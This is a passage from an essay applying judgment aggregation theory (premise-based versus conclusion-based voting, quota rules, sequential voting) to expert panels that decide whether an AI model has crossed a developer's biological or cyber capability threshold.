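The parity rule shows why the theorem needs even-number negatability. Under this rule, a panel with an odd number of members accepts a claim whenever an odd number of them accept it. *Judgment aggregation* (List and Puppe, 2007) points out that the rule gives consistent results when the agenda consists of two conditions and whether their answers match. That agenda is path-connected but not even-number negatable. Nobody would want to use the parity rule, since one extra supporter can turn a yes into a no. Nehring and Puppe's version of the theorem excludes it by requiring monotonicity, which means that extra support for a claim never causes the panel to drop it. With that requirement, a path-connected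 agenda is enough to force a dictatorship.

The theorem gives a further reason not to let a panel vote on its own connecting rule. Mongin shows that an agenda containing the verdict, the connecting rule, and the two conditions has both properties. Suppose a panel rejects the extra-help condition and the rule "crossed if and only if both conditions hold". In classical logic, if a condition fails and the rule is false, the model must have crossed the threshold, so the two rejections commit the panel to "crossed". Inferences like this complete the chains between answers, which leaves dictatorships as the only voting rules that meet the theorem's requirements.

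If everyone takes the rule as given, those steps disappear. A no to extra help leads to "not crossed", and "not crossed" together with a yes to extra help leads to a no on sufficiency. Nothing on the agenda leads from a no to a yes, so the agenda is not path-connected, and by the theorem some voting rule without a dictator must exist.

### One dissenter or one alarm

When all conditions must hold for a threshold to be crossed, the panel can require a unanimous yes before it answers yes on any condition or on the verdict. Otherwise, it answers no.

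The results are always consistent. If the panel says "crossed", every member has voted "crossed" and accepted every condition, so the panel accepts them all too. Conversely, if the panel accepts every condition, so does every member, and they all vote "crossed". The rule treats members equally and decides each question separately. It is possible despite List and Pettit's theorem only because it violates systematicity, since a yes needs all n votes and a no needs just one.

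This lets a single member block a "crossed" finding. Suppose nine of a panel's ten members accept both extra help and sufficiency, while the tenth accepts sufficiency but thinks 2021 tools could have given the same help. The panel must then find that the model gives no extra help and so has not crossed the threshold. If a second member doubts only sufficiency, the panel must reject both conditions, although nine of its ten members accept each one.

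When any one condition is enough to cross the threshold, the reverse rule keeps the panel consistent. The panel answers yes to a question if at least one member does. If the panel says "crossed", some member voted "crossed" and must have accepted a condition, so the panel accepts that condition too. If the panel accepts a condition, some member accepted it and therefore voted "crossed", so the panel says "crossed" too. On the cyber threshold, one member who thinks a model can develop zero-day exploits would be enough for a Critical finding, even if the other nine disagreed. Such a finding can halt development, so any member of this imaginary panel could stop the work alone.

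The two rules fail if they are swapped. Suppose a panel on the cyber threshold requires unanimity for a yes. Half its members think that the model can only develop zero-day exploits, and half think that it can only carry out novel attacks. Either ability is enough to cross the threshold, so everyone votes "crossed". The panel declares the model Critical but denies that it has either ability, because neither has unanimous support. Now suppose a panel on the biological threshold lets a single yes decide. One member accepts only the extra-help condition, another accepts only the sufficiency condition, and the rest accept neither. The panel accepts both conditions but rejects the verdict that follows from them, because nobody voted "crossed".

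Nehring and Puppe found a general test that explains these results. The test matches each answer in a minimally inconsistent set with a group of members big enough to make the panel adopt that answer. A monotonic rule that decides each question separately is always consistent if and only if the groups share at least one member, for every such set and every choice of groups. For the panel to adopt every answer in the set, the shared member would have to hold all of them, which a consistent person can't do.

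For the biological threshold, unanimity passes the test. The whole panel must agree to accept either the extra-help condition or the sufficiency condition, while one member's vote is enough for a verdict of "not crossed", and that member belongs to all three groups. A rule that requires only a single yes fails because each condition can be accepted on a different person's vote, which leaves the groups with no member in common. Majority voting fails because three majorities need not share a member.

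A quota just short of unanimity fails too. Suppose a panel of five needs four votes for a yes. If one member rejects only the extra-help condition and another rejects only the sufficiency condition, each condition passes with four votes, but only three members vote that the model has crossed the threshold.

List and Puppe report that, for agendas on which the conditions fix the verdict, a monotonic rule must be oligarchic if it decides each question separately, respects unanimity and always gives complete and consistent answers. Under such a rule, a fixed group of members decides whenever they all agree, and a preset answer applies whenever they don't. The group may be the whole panel, as in the two exceptions, a few senior specialists, or one person, which makes the rule a dictatorship. If all members must count equally, the group has to be the whole panel.

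The logical form of the threshold limits which preset answer a developer can choose. If any one condition is enough to cross the threshold, the developer can count every disagreement as "crossed", as someone worried about dangerous models might want. If all conditions must hold, the preset answer has to be no on every question, so disagreement blocks a finding that the threshold was crossed.

Ordinary majority voting still doesn't work if the panel can leave some questions open. Mongin describes theorems in which independence then leads to a different kind of oligarchy, where the panel accepts only what a fixed group of members all accept. Kretz and Puppe (2025) found a related pattern for choice functions, which record what a person would be willing to choose from each possible menu. Strict consistency requirements allow only dictatorship, while some weaker ones allow oligarchic rules.

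### Thresholds that combine "and" with "or"

Neither exception works if a panel divides a threshold into parts joined by both "and" and "or". For example, a model crosses a simplified version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can both find unknown flaws and build exploits for them, or if it can carry out novel attacks. Suppose a panel votes separately on each of these three abilities and on the verdict.

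If a single yes is enough, one member may accept only that the model can find flaws, and another only that it can build exploits, while nobody thinks it has crossed the threshold. The panel then accepts that the model has both abilities but rejects the verdict that it has crossed. If a yes needs unanimity, half the members may accept only the two exploit abilities and the other half only the novel-attack ability. Everyone then votes that the model has crossed, but the panel rejects all three abilities.

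No other combination of quotas solves this, because the agenda has both of the properties in the canonical theorem. A yes can now force a no, since a panel that says yes to finding flaws but "not crossed" must say no to building exploits. A no can also force a yes, since a panel that says no to finding flaws but "crossed" must say yes to novel attacks. Chains of such steps connect every answer to every other. The agenda is also even-number negatable, because "finds flaws", "builds exploits" and "not crossed" are inconsistent together but become consistent if the verdicts on both abilities are changed to no. Therefore, only dictatorships satisfy both independence and unanimity preservation.

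The panel could avoid this by voting on each of OpenAI's two descriptions as a whole, which would make the rule that one yes is enough consistent again. But the panel would no longer have an official answer on the separate abilities, and each member would have to combine their judgments of those abilities privately.

### The dispute over independence

All these results assume independence, so how much they matter depends on whether independence is a reasonable demand. In *Judgment aggregation*, Dietrich (2006) presents both the best-known defence of independence and a strong objection to it.

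The defence concerns the person who writes the ballot, who can change the outcome without changing anyone's mind by choosing which questions to ask. In Dietrich's example, a cabinet is split into three equal camps over a budget deficit and education spending. The first thinks that the country can afford a deficit and that, if it can, it should spend more on education, so this camp supports more spending. The second agrees that the country can afford a deficit, but not that it should spend more if it can. The third agrees that the country should spend more if it can afford a deficit, but not that it can afford one. Both of these camps oppose the extra spending. If the cabinet votes on the deficit and the spending, it rejects the spending. But it accepts both claims if it votes on whether the country can afford a deficit and whether it should spend more if it can, and together they imply that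 it should spend more.

Under independence, nobody can reverse the answer to a question by adding or removing other questions, as long as the panel keeps the same method for that question and always gives complete and consistent answers. In a related defence, List and Puppe argue that independence and monotonicity together protect a rule against a basic form of strategic voting.

This protection matters for capability thresholds because their wording often leaves open how to divide them into questions, and whoever divides them could affect the result. But independence protects only the answers to questions that appear on both ballots, so it does not stop someone from replacing a question with a logically related one. Dietrich shows that preventing every manipulation of the ballot would require independence even for compound claims that the members never vote on directly. He proves that only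 dictatorships and rules that always return the same answers meet this requirement, even for two questions with no logical connection.

The objection to independence is that it makes the panel ignore the links between propositions that create the problem. Even if a panel has accepted extra help, sufficiency and the rule that the two together mean "crossed", it cannot conclude "crossed" from them, because under independence its verdict may depend only on the members' votes on the verdict. Dietrich concludes that this undermines collective reasoning from premises, even without any impossibility theorem. List and Puppe build most of their survey around independence but do not fully endorse it.

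The objection is especially strong for a written threshold, because the definition settles the verdict once the panel has decided whether each condition is met. The members then have no further fact to judge. But their votes on the verdict show how many of them accept all the conditions at once, which the totals for each condition do not show. A panel that ignores these votes can announce that the model has crossed the threshold when every member thinks it has not, as in List's example with three conditions.

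Mongin thinks such a unanimous vote deserves less weight than it seems to. Three members might all vote "not crossed" for three different reasons, each of which the other two reject. He calls this spurious unanimity. He also describes a theorem of his and Dietrich's for a panel that must still respect unanimity on everything, but where independence applies only to the conditions. If the connecting rule is one of the conditions on the ballot, one member always dictates the answers to the conditions. If everyone accepts the rule in advance, the panel has other options, including majority voting when there are two conditions.

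Dietrich proposes requiring independence only for the conditions and deriving the verdict from them. Any combination of answers to the conditions must be possible, and together the answers must settle the verdict. He proves that for a panel with an odd number of members, only the premise-based procedure then gives complete and consistent answers in every case, treats all members equally, uses the same method for each condition and never counts extra support against an answer. In this procedure, the panel takes a majority vote on each condition and accepts the verdict that follows.

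Someone still has to decide which questions are the conditions. List and Pettit observe that one person's conclusion may be another's premise. List and Puppe note that if both conditions, the rule connecting them to the verdict, and the verdict itself are all open questions, any three of the four can serve as the premises. Each choice gives a different result for the votes in the biological table. For capability thresholds, the developer's text narrows the choice by defining "crossed" in terms of what the model can do.

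## Voting on the conditions or voting on the verdict

A simple alternative to the premise-based procedure is the conclusion-based procedure, in which the panel votes only once, on whether the model has crossed the threshold, and each member works through the conditions privately. Neither procedure can produce a contradiction between the conditions and the verdict, because the panel votes on only one of them.

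A panel has n members, where n is odd. Let c₁, …, cₖ be the conditions, V the verdict "crossed", and s(φ) the number of members who accept a claim φ.

- Premise-based procedure: the panel accepts a condition cᵢ if s(cᵢ) > n/2, and otherwise rejects it. It then applies the connecting rule to these results to get its answer on V.
- Conclusion-based procedure: the panel accepts V if s(V) > n/2, and otherwise rejects it. It gives no answer on c₁, …, cₖ.

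Suppose five specialists consider the biological threshold, reduced once more to two conditions that must both hold.

| Member | Extra help | Sufficiency | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no |
| 5 | no | no | no |
| Votes for yes | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Under the premise-based procedure, the panel accepts each condition by three votes to two, so it finds that the model has crossed the threshold. Under the conclusion-based procedure, it finds by three votes to two that the model has not, and it takes no position on either condition. An official combining the same five judgments from written reports, without a vote, would also have to choose between these procedures.

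The two procedures avoid List and Pettit's impossibility theorem in different ways. The premise-based procedure drops the independence requirement for the verdict. The conclusion-based procedure reduces the agenda to a single question, on which a majority vote can't be inconsistent, but it produces no group judgment on the conditions. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) leaves the conclusion-based procedure out of its analysis for that reason.

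### Which procedure finds more crossings

If all conditions must hold, a majority for "crossed" is also a majority for each condition. The premise-based procedure therefore gives "crossed" whenever the conclusion-based procedure does, and sometimes when it does not, as with the five specialists.

If any one condition is enough, the conclusion-based procedure instead gives "crossed" whenever the premise-based procedure does. It also gives "crossed" in some cases where the premise-based procedure does not, as with the cyber panel whose members split between zero-day exploits and novel attacks.

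A developer that used the same procedure for every threshold would therefore lean towards finding crossings on some and against finding them on others, purely because of their wording. A developer that wanted to lean towards caution on every threshold would have to vote on the conditions for the biological threshold and on the verdict for the cyber one. That policy is coherent, but the usual arguments for the two procedures do not support it. Those arguments concern public reasons and respect for members' opinions, neither of which depends on whether a threshold contains "and" or "or". The policy would need a defence based on the relative harms of missed crossings and false alarms.

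Neither procedure is consistently more cautious when a threshold mixes "and" with "or". Suppose again that a model crosses the cyber threshold if it can both find flaws and build exploits, or if it can carry out novel attacks. Three specialists vote on these three abilities.

- One accepts both exploit abilities, one accepts only finding flaws, and one accepts only building exploits. Each exploit ability gets two votes, so the premise-based procedure gives "crossed", although only one member thinks the model has crossed.
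- One accepts both exploit abilities, one accepts only novel attacks, and one accepts nothing. No ability gets more than one vote, so the premise-based procedure gives "not crossed", although two members think the model has crossed.

*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) gives a second estimate of how often the two procedures disagree when there are two conditions. The limit of 25% for large panels assumes that every judgment set is equally likely. If every possible probability distribution over judgment sets is treated as equally plausible instead, the figure approaches 12.5%. The corresponding figures for Condorcet's cycles with three candidates are about 8.8% and 6.75%. List claims that the problem deserves as much attention as the older voting paradoxes, but not that real panels behave like this.

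Long lists of alternative conditions, like long lists of requirements, make the two procedures more likely to disagree. If any one condition is enough, and each member independently has the same probability of accepting each, the procedures almost always disagree in a large panel when that probability is between 29% and 50% for two conditions, or between 16% and 50% for four. A developer that lists many alternative conditions for a Critical rating, in an effort to be thorough, could therefore have a panel that rejects every condition even though most of its members think the model is dangerous.

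### Reasons that outsiders can challenge

In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit (2001) defends the premise-based procedure because he thinks people should be able to contest the decisions that affect them. To do this, they need to know the reasons for a decision, be able to question them, and be able to expect the group to change course if they turn out to be bad. This is possible only if the group's decisions follow from reasons it has accepted as a group. Pettit calls such a group "conversable".

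If the five specialists vote on the verdict and clear the model, the panel can't justify its finding to an outside reviewer. It can't say that the help was already available in 2021 or that the help is too weak, because most members reject the first claim and most reject the second. Individual members have reasons for the finding, but the panel as a body has none, so the reviewer has no argument to refute. Pettit compares such a group to a person who thinks that a car is desirable and that a Volvo is the best car to get, but decides against getting a Volvo.

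Pettit also argues that only the support for each condition should matter. The result of a verdict vote depends partly on how far the groups accepting each condition overlap, and he thinks the amount of overlap is not itself a reason for or against anything. This seems unconvincing for a capability threshold, because the members who accept every condition are exactly those who believe the danger is real, and it would be odd to ignore how many of them there are.

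His argument from consistency over time is harder to answer. A group's past decisions limit what it can consistently decide later, much as a political party's promises on tax and spending limit its other spending plans. Suppose A, B and C, the three specialists who divided over the biological threshold, meet three times. In January they decide, two to one, that a certain kind of laboratory guidance goes beyond what 2021 tools offered. In April they decide, two to one, that guidance of this kind is enough for a novice to create a known threat. In July a new model offers that guidance, and they vote two to one that the model has not crossed the threshold. They voted on only one question each time, but the three decisions are inconsistent. The panel must either let its earlier findings settle the July case or withdraw one of them.

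Pettit accepts that a whole electorate could not work in this way, because a group that large will not agree on which considerations are relevant. The argument applies most directly to bodies that an outside authority has told to decide on particular grounds, and he lists promotion committees, trusts and public boards with a specific brief. A panel that applies a published threshold is such a body, so it can't easily claim that its reasons are nobody else's concern.

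As a compromise, the panel could vote on the verdict and each member could publish their own reasons, as the judges on a court often do. Pettit rejects this, partly because many groups have too many members for outsiders to question each one, and partly because a group continues while its membership changes. A panel of five is small enough for outsiders to question every member, but turnover is still a problem, because a developer will apply the same threshold to many models over several years, and a departed member's reasons do not bind a successor.

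### What the members believe

The opposing view starts from the fact that people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In its extreme form, which List calls the "minimal liberal account", a group should decide only what it must in order to act, and should leave its members' reasons private. The group doesn't need collective reasons once enough members agree on the action, and it may be unable to agree on them. An official statement of reasons can also offend people who would happily have supported the decision alone.

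In List's example, a legislature must decide whether to protect a natural habitat. Some legislators want to protect it for its beauty, others for its rare species, its religious importance or the tourists it attracts. All of them support protection, but a majority rejects each reason for it. If any one reason is enough to justify protection, the premise-based procedure rejects a policy that every legislator supports. List calls decisions without agreed reasons "incompletely theorized", a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

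This argument is weaker for a capability threshold than for a habitat. Legislators may reasonably refuse to take an official position on God's creation, but whether a novice can follow a model's instructions is a factual question that does not involve any member's religion or philosophy. The developer has also already announced that the answer matters.

The argument has some force when applied to the reasons behind each condition. Two specialists may both think that a model's help is sufficient, one because of a laboratory study and the other because of what expert attackers achieved with the model. The panel can record that the condition is met without deciding which kind of evidence was better. Every procedure leaves some reasons private in this way, so a panel is choosing how detailed the questions it votes on should be. List similarly treats the two accounts as opposite ends of a scale.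 The philosopher John Rawls takes a middle position, in which citizens publicly settle political considerations but not metaphysical ones.

A separate and stronger argument here is that the procedure should respect what the members think. A commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post that summarises Pettit's argument, says that the defendant in the contract case should win because two of the three judges believe the defendant did not break the contract. The premise-based procedure rounds each divided vote to "true" or "false" and then derives the verdict from the rounded values as if they were facts. The commenter points out that logical inference preserves truth but not plausibility, so two claims can each be plausible while their combination isn't.

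Three of the five specialists accept each condition, and two accept both. The premise-based procedure rounds each three-to-two majority up to unanimity, so it issues the same finding as it would if all five had accepted both conditions.

A reply in the same discussion gives a practical reason to vote on the conditions anyway. The executors of a trust might have to vote separately on whether an investment fits the letter of the founder's instructions and whether it fits their spirit, so that nobody could later accuse them of overlooking either. That is a good reason to make the members consider each condition, but not obviously a reason to derive the verdict from the totals, since the executors could discuss and record both questions and then vote on the investment.

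Dietrich and Mongin study the requirement that a panel adopt any verdict all its members accept, which is much weaker than requiring it to follow the majority's verdict. When two conditions must both hold, a panel that takes a majority vote on each always meets this requirement, because any two majorities share at least one member. With three conditions it can fail, as in List's example, where the panel declares a crossing that no member believes occurred.

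Changing the quota doesn't always solve this. Suppose there are at least three conditions, all of which must hold for a yes verdict, and the panel decides each one only from the votes on that condition, using the same test for every condition and for both yes and no. Suppose also that its answers are always complete and consistent, and that it never overrules a unanimous opinion. Dietrich and Mongin's results then imply that one member dictates the panel's answers on all the conditions, and therefore the verdict. Mongin (2018), in *The Present and Future of Judgement Aggregation Theory*, concludes that judges who take majority votes on the issues may overrule their own unanimous view of the case. He thinks this makes voting on the issues less safe than its supporters have often suggested.

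### How the questions divide

A panel that votes on the conditions still has to decide what they are, and that choice can change its finding. Suppose three specialists consider all three conditions of the biological threshold, where sufficiency again means that the help would be enough for someone able to use it. A accepts all three. B thinks the model gives new and powerful help that only trained people could use, so B rejects only the novices condition. C thinks novices could use the help and succeed but could have found it with the tools of 2021, so C rejects only the extra-help condition.

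If the panel votes on each condition separately, extra help and novices each pass by two votes to one, sufficiency passes unanimously, and the finding is "crossed". If the ballot instead combines extra help and novices into one question, it asks whether the model gives novices usable help that they could not have had in 2021. Only A answers yes, so the panel rejects the combined condition by two votes to one and the finding is "not crossed".

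There are five ways to group the three conditions on a ballot.

| Questions on the ballot | Votes for yes | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Extra help / novices / sufficiency | 2, 2, 3 | crossed |
| Extra help with sufficiency / novices | 2, 2 | crossed |
| Novices with sufficiency / extra help | 2, 2 | crossed |
| Extra help with novices / sufficiency | 1, 3 | not crossed |
| All three together | 1 | not crossed |

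When all conditions must hold, combining questions can change a finding from "crossed" to "not crossed" but never the reverse, because everyone who answers yes to a combined question also answers yes to each of its parts. When any one condition is enough, combining questions can only change "not crossed" to "crossed". If the panel combines all the conditions into one question, it is voting on the verdict. The conclusion-based procedure is therefore the coarsest version of the premise-based one, and many procedures fall between the two.

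Whoever drafts the ballot can therefore sometimes decide the finding, which is the worry that motivates the independence condition. The commenter on the forum post thinks this is decisive, and argues that if the real question is whether the contract was broken, the ballot should ask that, and anyone who sees a different question should ask why. Mongin sees the same flexibility as an opportunity, because courts could prevent some conflicts by restructuring the questions beforehand. His experiments with small examples suggest that slight changes might be enough. He notes that legal scholars have paid more attention to judges who revise their opinions afterwards.

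The wording of the threshold can help a panel choose between the ballots. OpenAI's definition requires the same help to be both new and usable by novices. Only the combined question keeps this link, so it is the more faithful ballot, and with the votes of A, B and C it gives "not crossed". OpenAI has already divided the cyber threshold, and a panel would need a good reason to divide it further.

Where the text doesn't specify whether to vote on the conditions or the verdict, a sensible test is whether the conditions can be judged separately, a feature Pettit includes in his description of the dilemma. A university that requires excellence in both teaching and research for tenure can ask about each separately, because judging someone's lectures doesn't require judging their articles. Whether a model gives extra help and whether it gives that help to novices are harder to separate, because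 a specialist can't judge whether the help is new without first asking which people it is new to.

Pettit himself combines questions when the result of separate votes looks wrong. In a case he takes from Kornhauser and Sager, a defendant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the complaint about evidence, another accepts only the complaint about the confession, and the third accepts neither. Under the premise-based procedure, the defendant gets no retrial, although two of the three judges favor one. The panel on the cyber threshold that split between zero-day exploits and novel attacks voted in the same pattern.

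Pettit agrees that denying the retrial would be implausible, and he offers several ways to avoid it. The court could treat the majority for a retrial as more compelling than either vote on the grounds, and revise one of those votes to match. It could decide that the only question was whether at least one of the two complaints was justified. Or it could hold that in such cases the main aim is to avoid wrongly refusing a retrial.

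These repairs are reasonable, but they weaken his position. Each begins with the group noticing that the separate votes have produced an unwelcome result. If a group may redraw its questions whenever this happens, its reasons no longer bind it in the way that made it possible to argue with. The repairs would be less troubling if the group adopted them as a policy before anyone voted. For instance, a developer could announce that the panel will vote on the whole disjunction for any threshold with an OR in it, because a missed crossing there would be worse than a false alarm.

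### When the dispute is about the rule

Both procedures behave differently if voters can dispute the rule connecting the conditions to the verdict. *Introduction to Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) applies them to a climate policy example in which the rule is one of the claims put to a vote.

| | Emissions cause warming | If they do, we should cut them | We should cut them |
|---|---|---|---|
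| Person 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Person 2 | yes | no | no |
| Person 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority on each question | yes | yes | no |
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes |
| Conclusion-based | – | – | no |

The votes follow the familiar pattern, but the disagreement is of a different kind. Person 3 doubts a scientific claim, while person 2 accepts the science but denies that it settles what to do. The premise-based procedure overrides both doubts. In a developer's framework, the second question would be whether a model that has crossed a threshold should have stronger safeguards, and the company has answered that in advance. A specialist who thinks the safeguards are excessive should not express this through a vote on the model's abilities, and asking separate questions makes it easier to notice if one does.

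Members may also agree about every condition and disagree only about the rule. Suppose all three specialists accept that a model gives extra help, that novices can use the help, and that the help is sufficient as the ballot describes it. But two of them read OpenAI's definition as also requiring help with obtaining materials, which the model does not give. They vote "not crossed", so the conclusion-based procedure gives that verdict.

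The outcome of the premise-based procedure depends on whether the panel may vote on the rule. If the developer has fixed the rule, the panel must find that the model has crossed the threshold, although two of its three members disagree. If the panel may vote on the rule, it rejects the rule by two votes to one. In classical logic, "not crossed" then follows, because all the conditions hold and the rule linking them to "crossed" is false.

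But Dietrich and Mongin prefer to read a legal rule as a claim about what would follow if the conditions held. On that reading, rejecting the rule may not settle the verdict. The panel can deny that meeting the listed conditions would make a model count as "crossed" without saying that this model hasn't crossed. It would then have an answer on every condition but no verdict.

A panel could also derive its view of the rule from its other votes. Dietrich and Mongin observe that common-law judges in Britain and the United States sometimes revise their understanding of the law in light of a case. This removes the conflict, because the rule changes whenever the votes would otherwise contradict it. It would work badly for a capability threshold, because the definition of "crossed" would shift slightly with each model the panel assessed, and the developer's promise to act at a fixed level would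 lose its meaning.

It would be better to turn the disagreement into another condition. The two specialists who want help with materials to count can ask for a separate question about it, and the people responsible for the text can decide whether the definition includes it. The panel then votes on facts again. The dispute remains, but people with the authority to settle it can now do so before anyone knows what the panel thinks of a particular model.

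### The argument over appellate courts

Courts with several judges have faced this choice for longer than safety panels have, and legal scholars still disagree about it. They call the premise-based procedure issue-based voting and the conclusion-based procedure case-based voting. Mongin reports that David Post and Steven Salop support issue-based voting without reservation, that John Rogers supports case-based voting just as firmly, and that Kornhauser and Sager think the better method depends on the case. Issue-based voting has tended to attract more sympathy.

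Kornhauser and Sager would let the court choose the method by a further vote, which they call a metavote. This makes the choice explicit, but if the judges already know how they have divided on the issues, they also know which outcome each method would produce, and the vote on the method may become a second vote on the case. A developer could avoid this by setting the method when it writes the threshold.

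Mongin criticizes the arguments on both sides for mixing formal questions, such as which method more reliably yields a definite answer, with legal ones, such as which better protects the defendant. Formal reasoning can partly answer the question about defendants. If a conviction requires the prosecution to prove several elements, a judge who votes to convict must accept all of them, so case-based voting can never convict where issue-based voting would acquit. If the defendant can escape conviction by establishing any one of several defences, every judge who accepts a defence votes to acquit, so case-based voting again convicts no more often.

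Some of the arguments also do not distinguish the best way to settle one case from the best way to make law for later ones. A vote on the issues gives later courts rulings to follow, while a majority for an outcome alone may not show which points the court accepted. Developers have a similar interest in precedent, since they apply the same definitions to one model after another.

Court records don't show clearly how much the choice matters. Researchers who looked for conflicts between the two methods in American courts usually concluded that they were rare. Kornhauser and Sager found a few striking examples in US Supreme Court decisions, but later critics disputed even some of those. Mongin warns that these searches do not properly distinguish rare conflicts from ones that are hard to see. American courts do not always state each judge's position on each issue in their final judgments, and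 even the Supreme Court, which reveals more than the others, sometimes leaves this out. Justices have also reversed their own opinions in some of the cases that scholars discuss, which can remove a conflict from the final result.

A safety panel that published only its finding would be just as hard to check, and publishing vote totals for each condition would not be enough either. The five specialists split three to two on both conditions, but a panel in which the same three members accepted both conditions and the other two accepted neither would have the same totals. For that second panel, both procedures give the verdict that the model has crossed the threshold. An outsider could tell the two panels apart only from a record of each member's answers to all the questions.

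## Supermajorities, fixed voting order and closest consistent outcomes

A panel that wants official answers on both the conditions and the verdict can change how it counts votes instead of dropping questions from the ballot. It can require more than a simple majority, let earlier votes bind later ones, or adopt the consistent set of answers closest to its members' views.

### Raising the quota

Suppose a panel accepts an answer, yes or no, only if more than a fixed share of the members give it, and otherwise leaves the question open. If a danger threshold has k conditions that must all hold, the panel never contradicts itself when that share is k/(k + 1). With two conditions, an answer needs more than two-thirds of the votes; with three, more than three-quarters; and with five, more than five-sixths. The same shares apply when any one of k conditions is enough.

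The reason is the size of the minimally inconsistent sets. Every contradiction contains one, and the largest here has k + 1 answers, a yes on each of the k conditions plus "not crossed". If all n members are consistent, each rejects at least one of these answers, so there are at least n rejections in total. But if the panel accepted every answer in the set, each would have more than k/(k + 1) of the votes. Fewer than n/(k + 1) members would then reject each answer, giving fewer than n rejections in total, so the panel can't have accepted them all.

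Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, prove that if every answer has the same quota, that quota must exceed n − n/z, where z is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set. An older bound, which List and Puppe trace to List's doctoral thesis, used the number of questions on the agenda instead of z. The two bounds are the same for simple thresholds but not for mixed ones. The version of the cyber threshold with three abilities (finding flaws, building exploits, novel attacks) has four questions, but no minimally inconsistent set has more than three answers, so more than two-thirds of the votes is enough. The older bound required more than three-quarters.

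Because votes are whole numbers, supermajority rules can have odd effects on small panels. A panel of five needs four votes when there are two or three conditions, and unanimity when there are four or more. On a panel of four, a simple majority already takes three votes, so ordinary majority voting on two conditions is safe, apart from ties, which it leaves unresolved.

A high quota can leave questions unanswered. In the earlier example, a panel of five needs four votes for a yes, and one member rejects only extra help while another rejects only sufficiency. Both conditions pass. If a no also needs four votes, the verdict stays open at three votes to two, even though a yes follows from the panel's two findings. Dietrich and List show that, for thresholds like these, a single quota for all answers rules out such gaps only if it is unanimity.

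The panel could draw the missing inference itself without risking contradiction, but it might then reach a verdict that only a minority of members support. On a panel of seven with a quota of five, three members might accept both conditions, two might accept only extra help, and two might accept only sufficiency. Each condition then passes with five votes, and the panel infers a crossing that four members deny.

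The votes would also often leave questions open. If every judgment set is equally likely, the votes of a five-member panel with a quota of four leave each condition open 62.5% of the time and the verdict about 35% of the time.

### A low quota for "crossed"

A developer worried about missed crossings might want "crossed" to need only a few votes. Dietrich and List's general inequality shows when this is safe. Write q(p) for the number of votes that an answer p needs. The panel's answers are always consistent if and only if, for every minimally inconsistent set Z,

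∑ q(p) > n(|Z| − 1),

where the sum runs over the answers in Z and |Z| is the number of answers in it. An answer can pass with at most n − q(p) members against it. The inequality requires these allowances for dissent to add up to less than n across the set, which leaves too little room for every member to reject something.

Suppose a panel of ten sets a quota of three votes for "crossed" on the biological threshold, simplified to two conditions, extra help and sufficiency. "Crossed" is inconsistent with "no extra help", so the quotas for those two verdicts must total more than ten. The panel therefore needs at least eight votes to reject either condition, and at least eight for "not crossed". Accepting both conditions along with "not crossed" would also be inconsistent, so those three quotas must total more than 20. Quotas of seven, seven and eight are enough.

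These quotas never produce a contradiction, but they can produce a strange finding. If three members accept both conditions and seven accept neither, the panel declares that the model has crossed the threshold without taking a position on either condition. For example, it can't declare that the model gives extra help, because only three members think so, and it can't deny it, because the seven votes against are one short of the quota.

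Lowering the quotas for the conditions to three would close this gap but create a worse problem. Even if "not crossed" needed all ten votes, the quotas would add up to only 3 + 3 + 10 = 16, and they have to exceed 20. Three members could then pass extra help and three others could pass sufficiency, while all ten voted "not crossed".

The cyber threshold suits a low quota much better. The panel can require three votes for a yes on either ability or on "crossed", and all ten votes for any no. The critical total is then 3 + 10 + 10 = 23, so the panel's answers are consistent, and it also accepts everything that follows from them. A question stays open only if one or two members say yes. The panel may still rate a model Critical without accepting that it has either ability, for example when two members accept only zero-day exploits and a third accepts only novel attacks. A low quota for "crossed"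 is therefore workable when any one condition is enough, but awkward when all must hold.

A developer can test proposed quotas quickly because the biological threshold requires checking only six inequalities, whatever the size of the panel. By comparison, ten members can vote on two conditions in 4¹⁰ (about a million) ways.

The wording of the threshold can also allow unequal quotas. List and Puppe describe a case in which two premises together guarantee a conclusion, but the conclusion can also be true without them. If the group decides the conclusion by simple majority and accepts each premise only with at least three-quarters of the votes, its answers are always complete and consistent. A framework could use this method if it listed its conditions as sufficient signs of danger rather than as the definition of danger. OpenAI's thresholds are definitions, so the method doesn't apply to them.

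Some panels might prefer a low quota for every answer. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* examines such rules. With two conditions, they accept any answer that at least a third of the members give. The panel may then accept both "crossed" and "not crossed", so its results are best read as a list of views still under consideration. Every consistent member holds at least one of "no extra help", "not sufficient" and "crossed", so at least one of these three answers always makes the list.

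### What the default has to do

A developer with a model ready for release can do little with an unanswered question, so a panel with high quotas needs a default answer. The obvious default, recording a no whenever yes falls short of the quota, brings the contradiction back in the panel of five.

A default therefore has to complete the judgment set as a whole. The panel should keep every answer that met its quota, add whatever follows from those answers, and only then use the default to choose among the consistent sets that remain. Accepting both conditions overrides a default of "not crossed", and rejecting either one overrides a default of "crossed". If a default of "crossed" does apply, the panel must also accept any condition it left open.

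A quota of more than two-thirds requires all three votes from A, B and C, the specialists who split over the biological threshold. No verdict gets all three, so the default determines the entire finding. On a small, divided panel, the choice of default can matter more than the choice of quota.

### Letting earlier votes bind later ones

Under a sequential rule, the panel takes its questions one at a time. If its earlier answers settle a question, it adopts the answer that follows from them. If not, it votes. The results are always consistent, because the panel votes only when either answer would be compatible with its earlier ones.

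Applied to A, B and C, whose majorities accept both conditions and reject "crossed", the six possible orders give three different results.

| Order of questions | Extra help | Sufficiency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions, then verdict | yes, by vote | yes, by vote | crossed, by implication |
| Extra help and verdict in either order, then sufficiency | yes, by vote | no, by implication | not crossed, by vote |
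| Sufficiency and verdict in either order, then extra help | no, by implication | yes, by vote | not crossed, by vote |

Whichever question the panel decides last, it must decide against the majority on that question. If the panel votes on the conditions first, it overrides the two members who voted "not crossed", as the premise-based procedure does. If it votes on the verdict first, it clears the model, accepts one condition, and must then reject the other, although two of the three members accept that condition.

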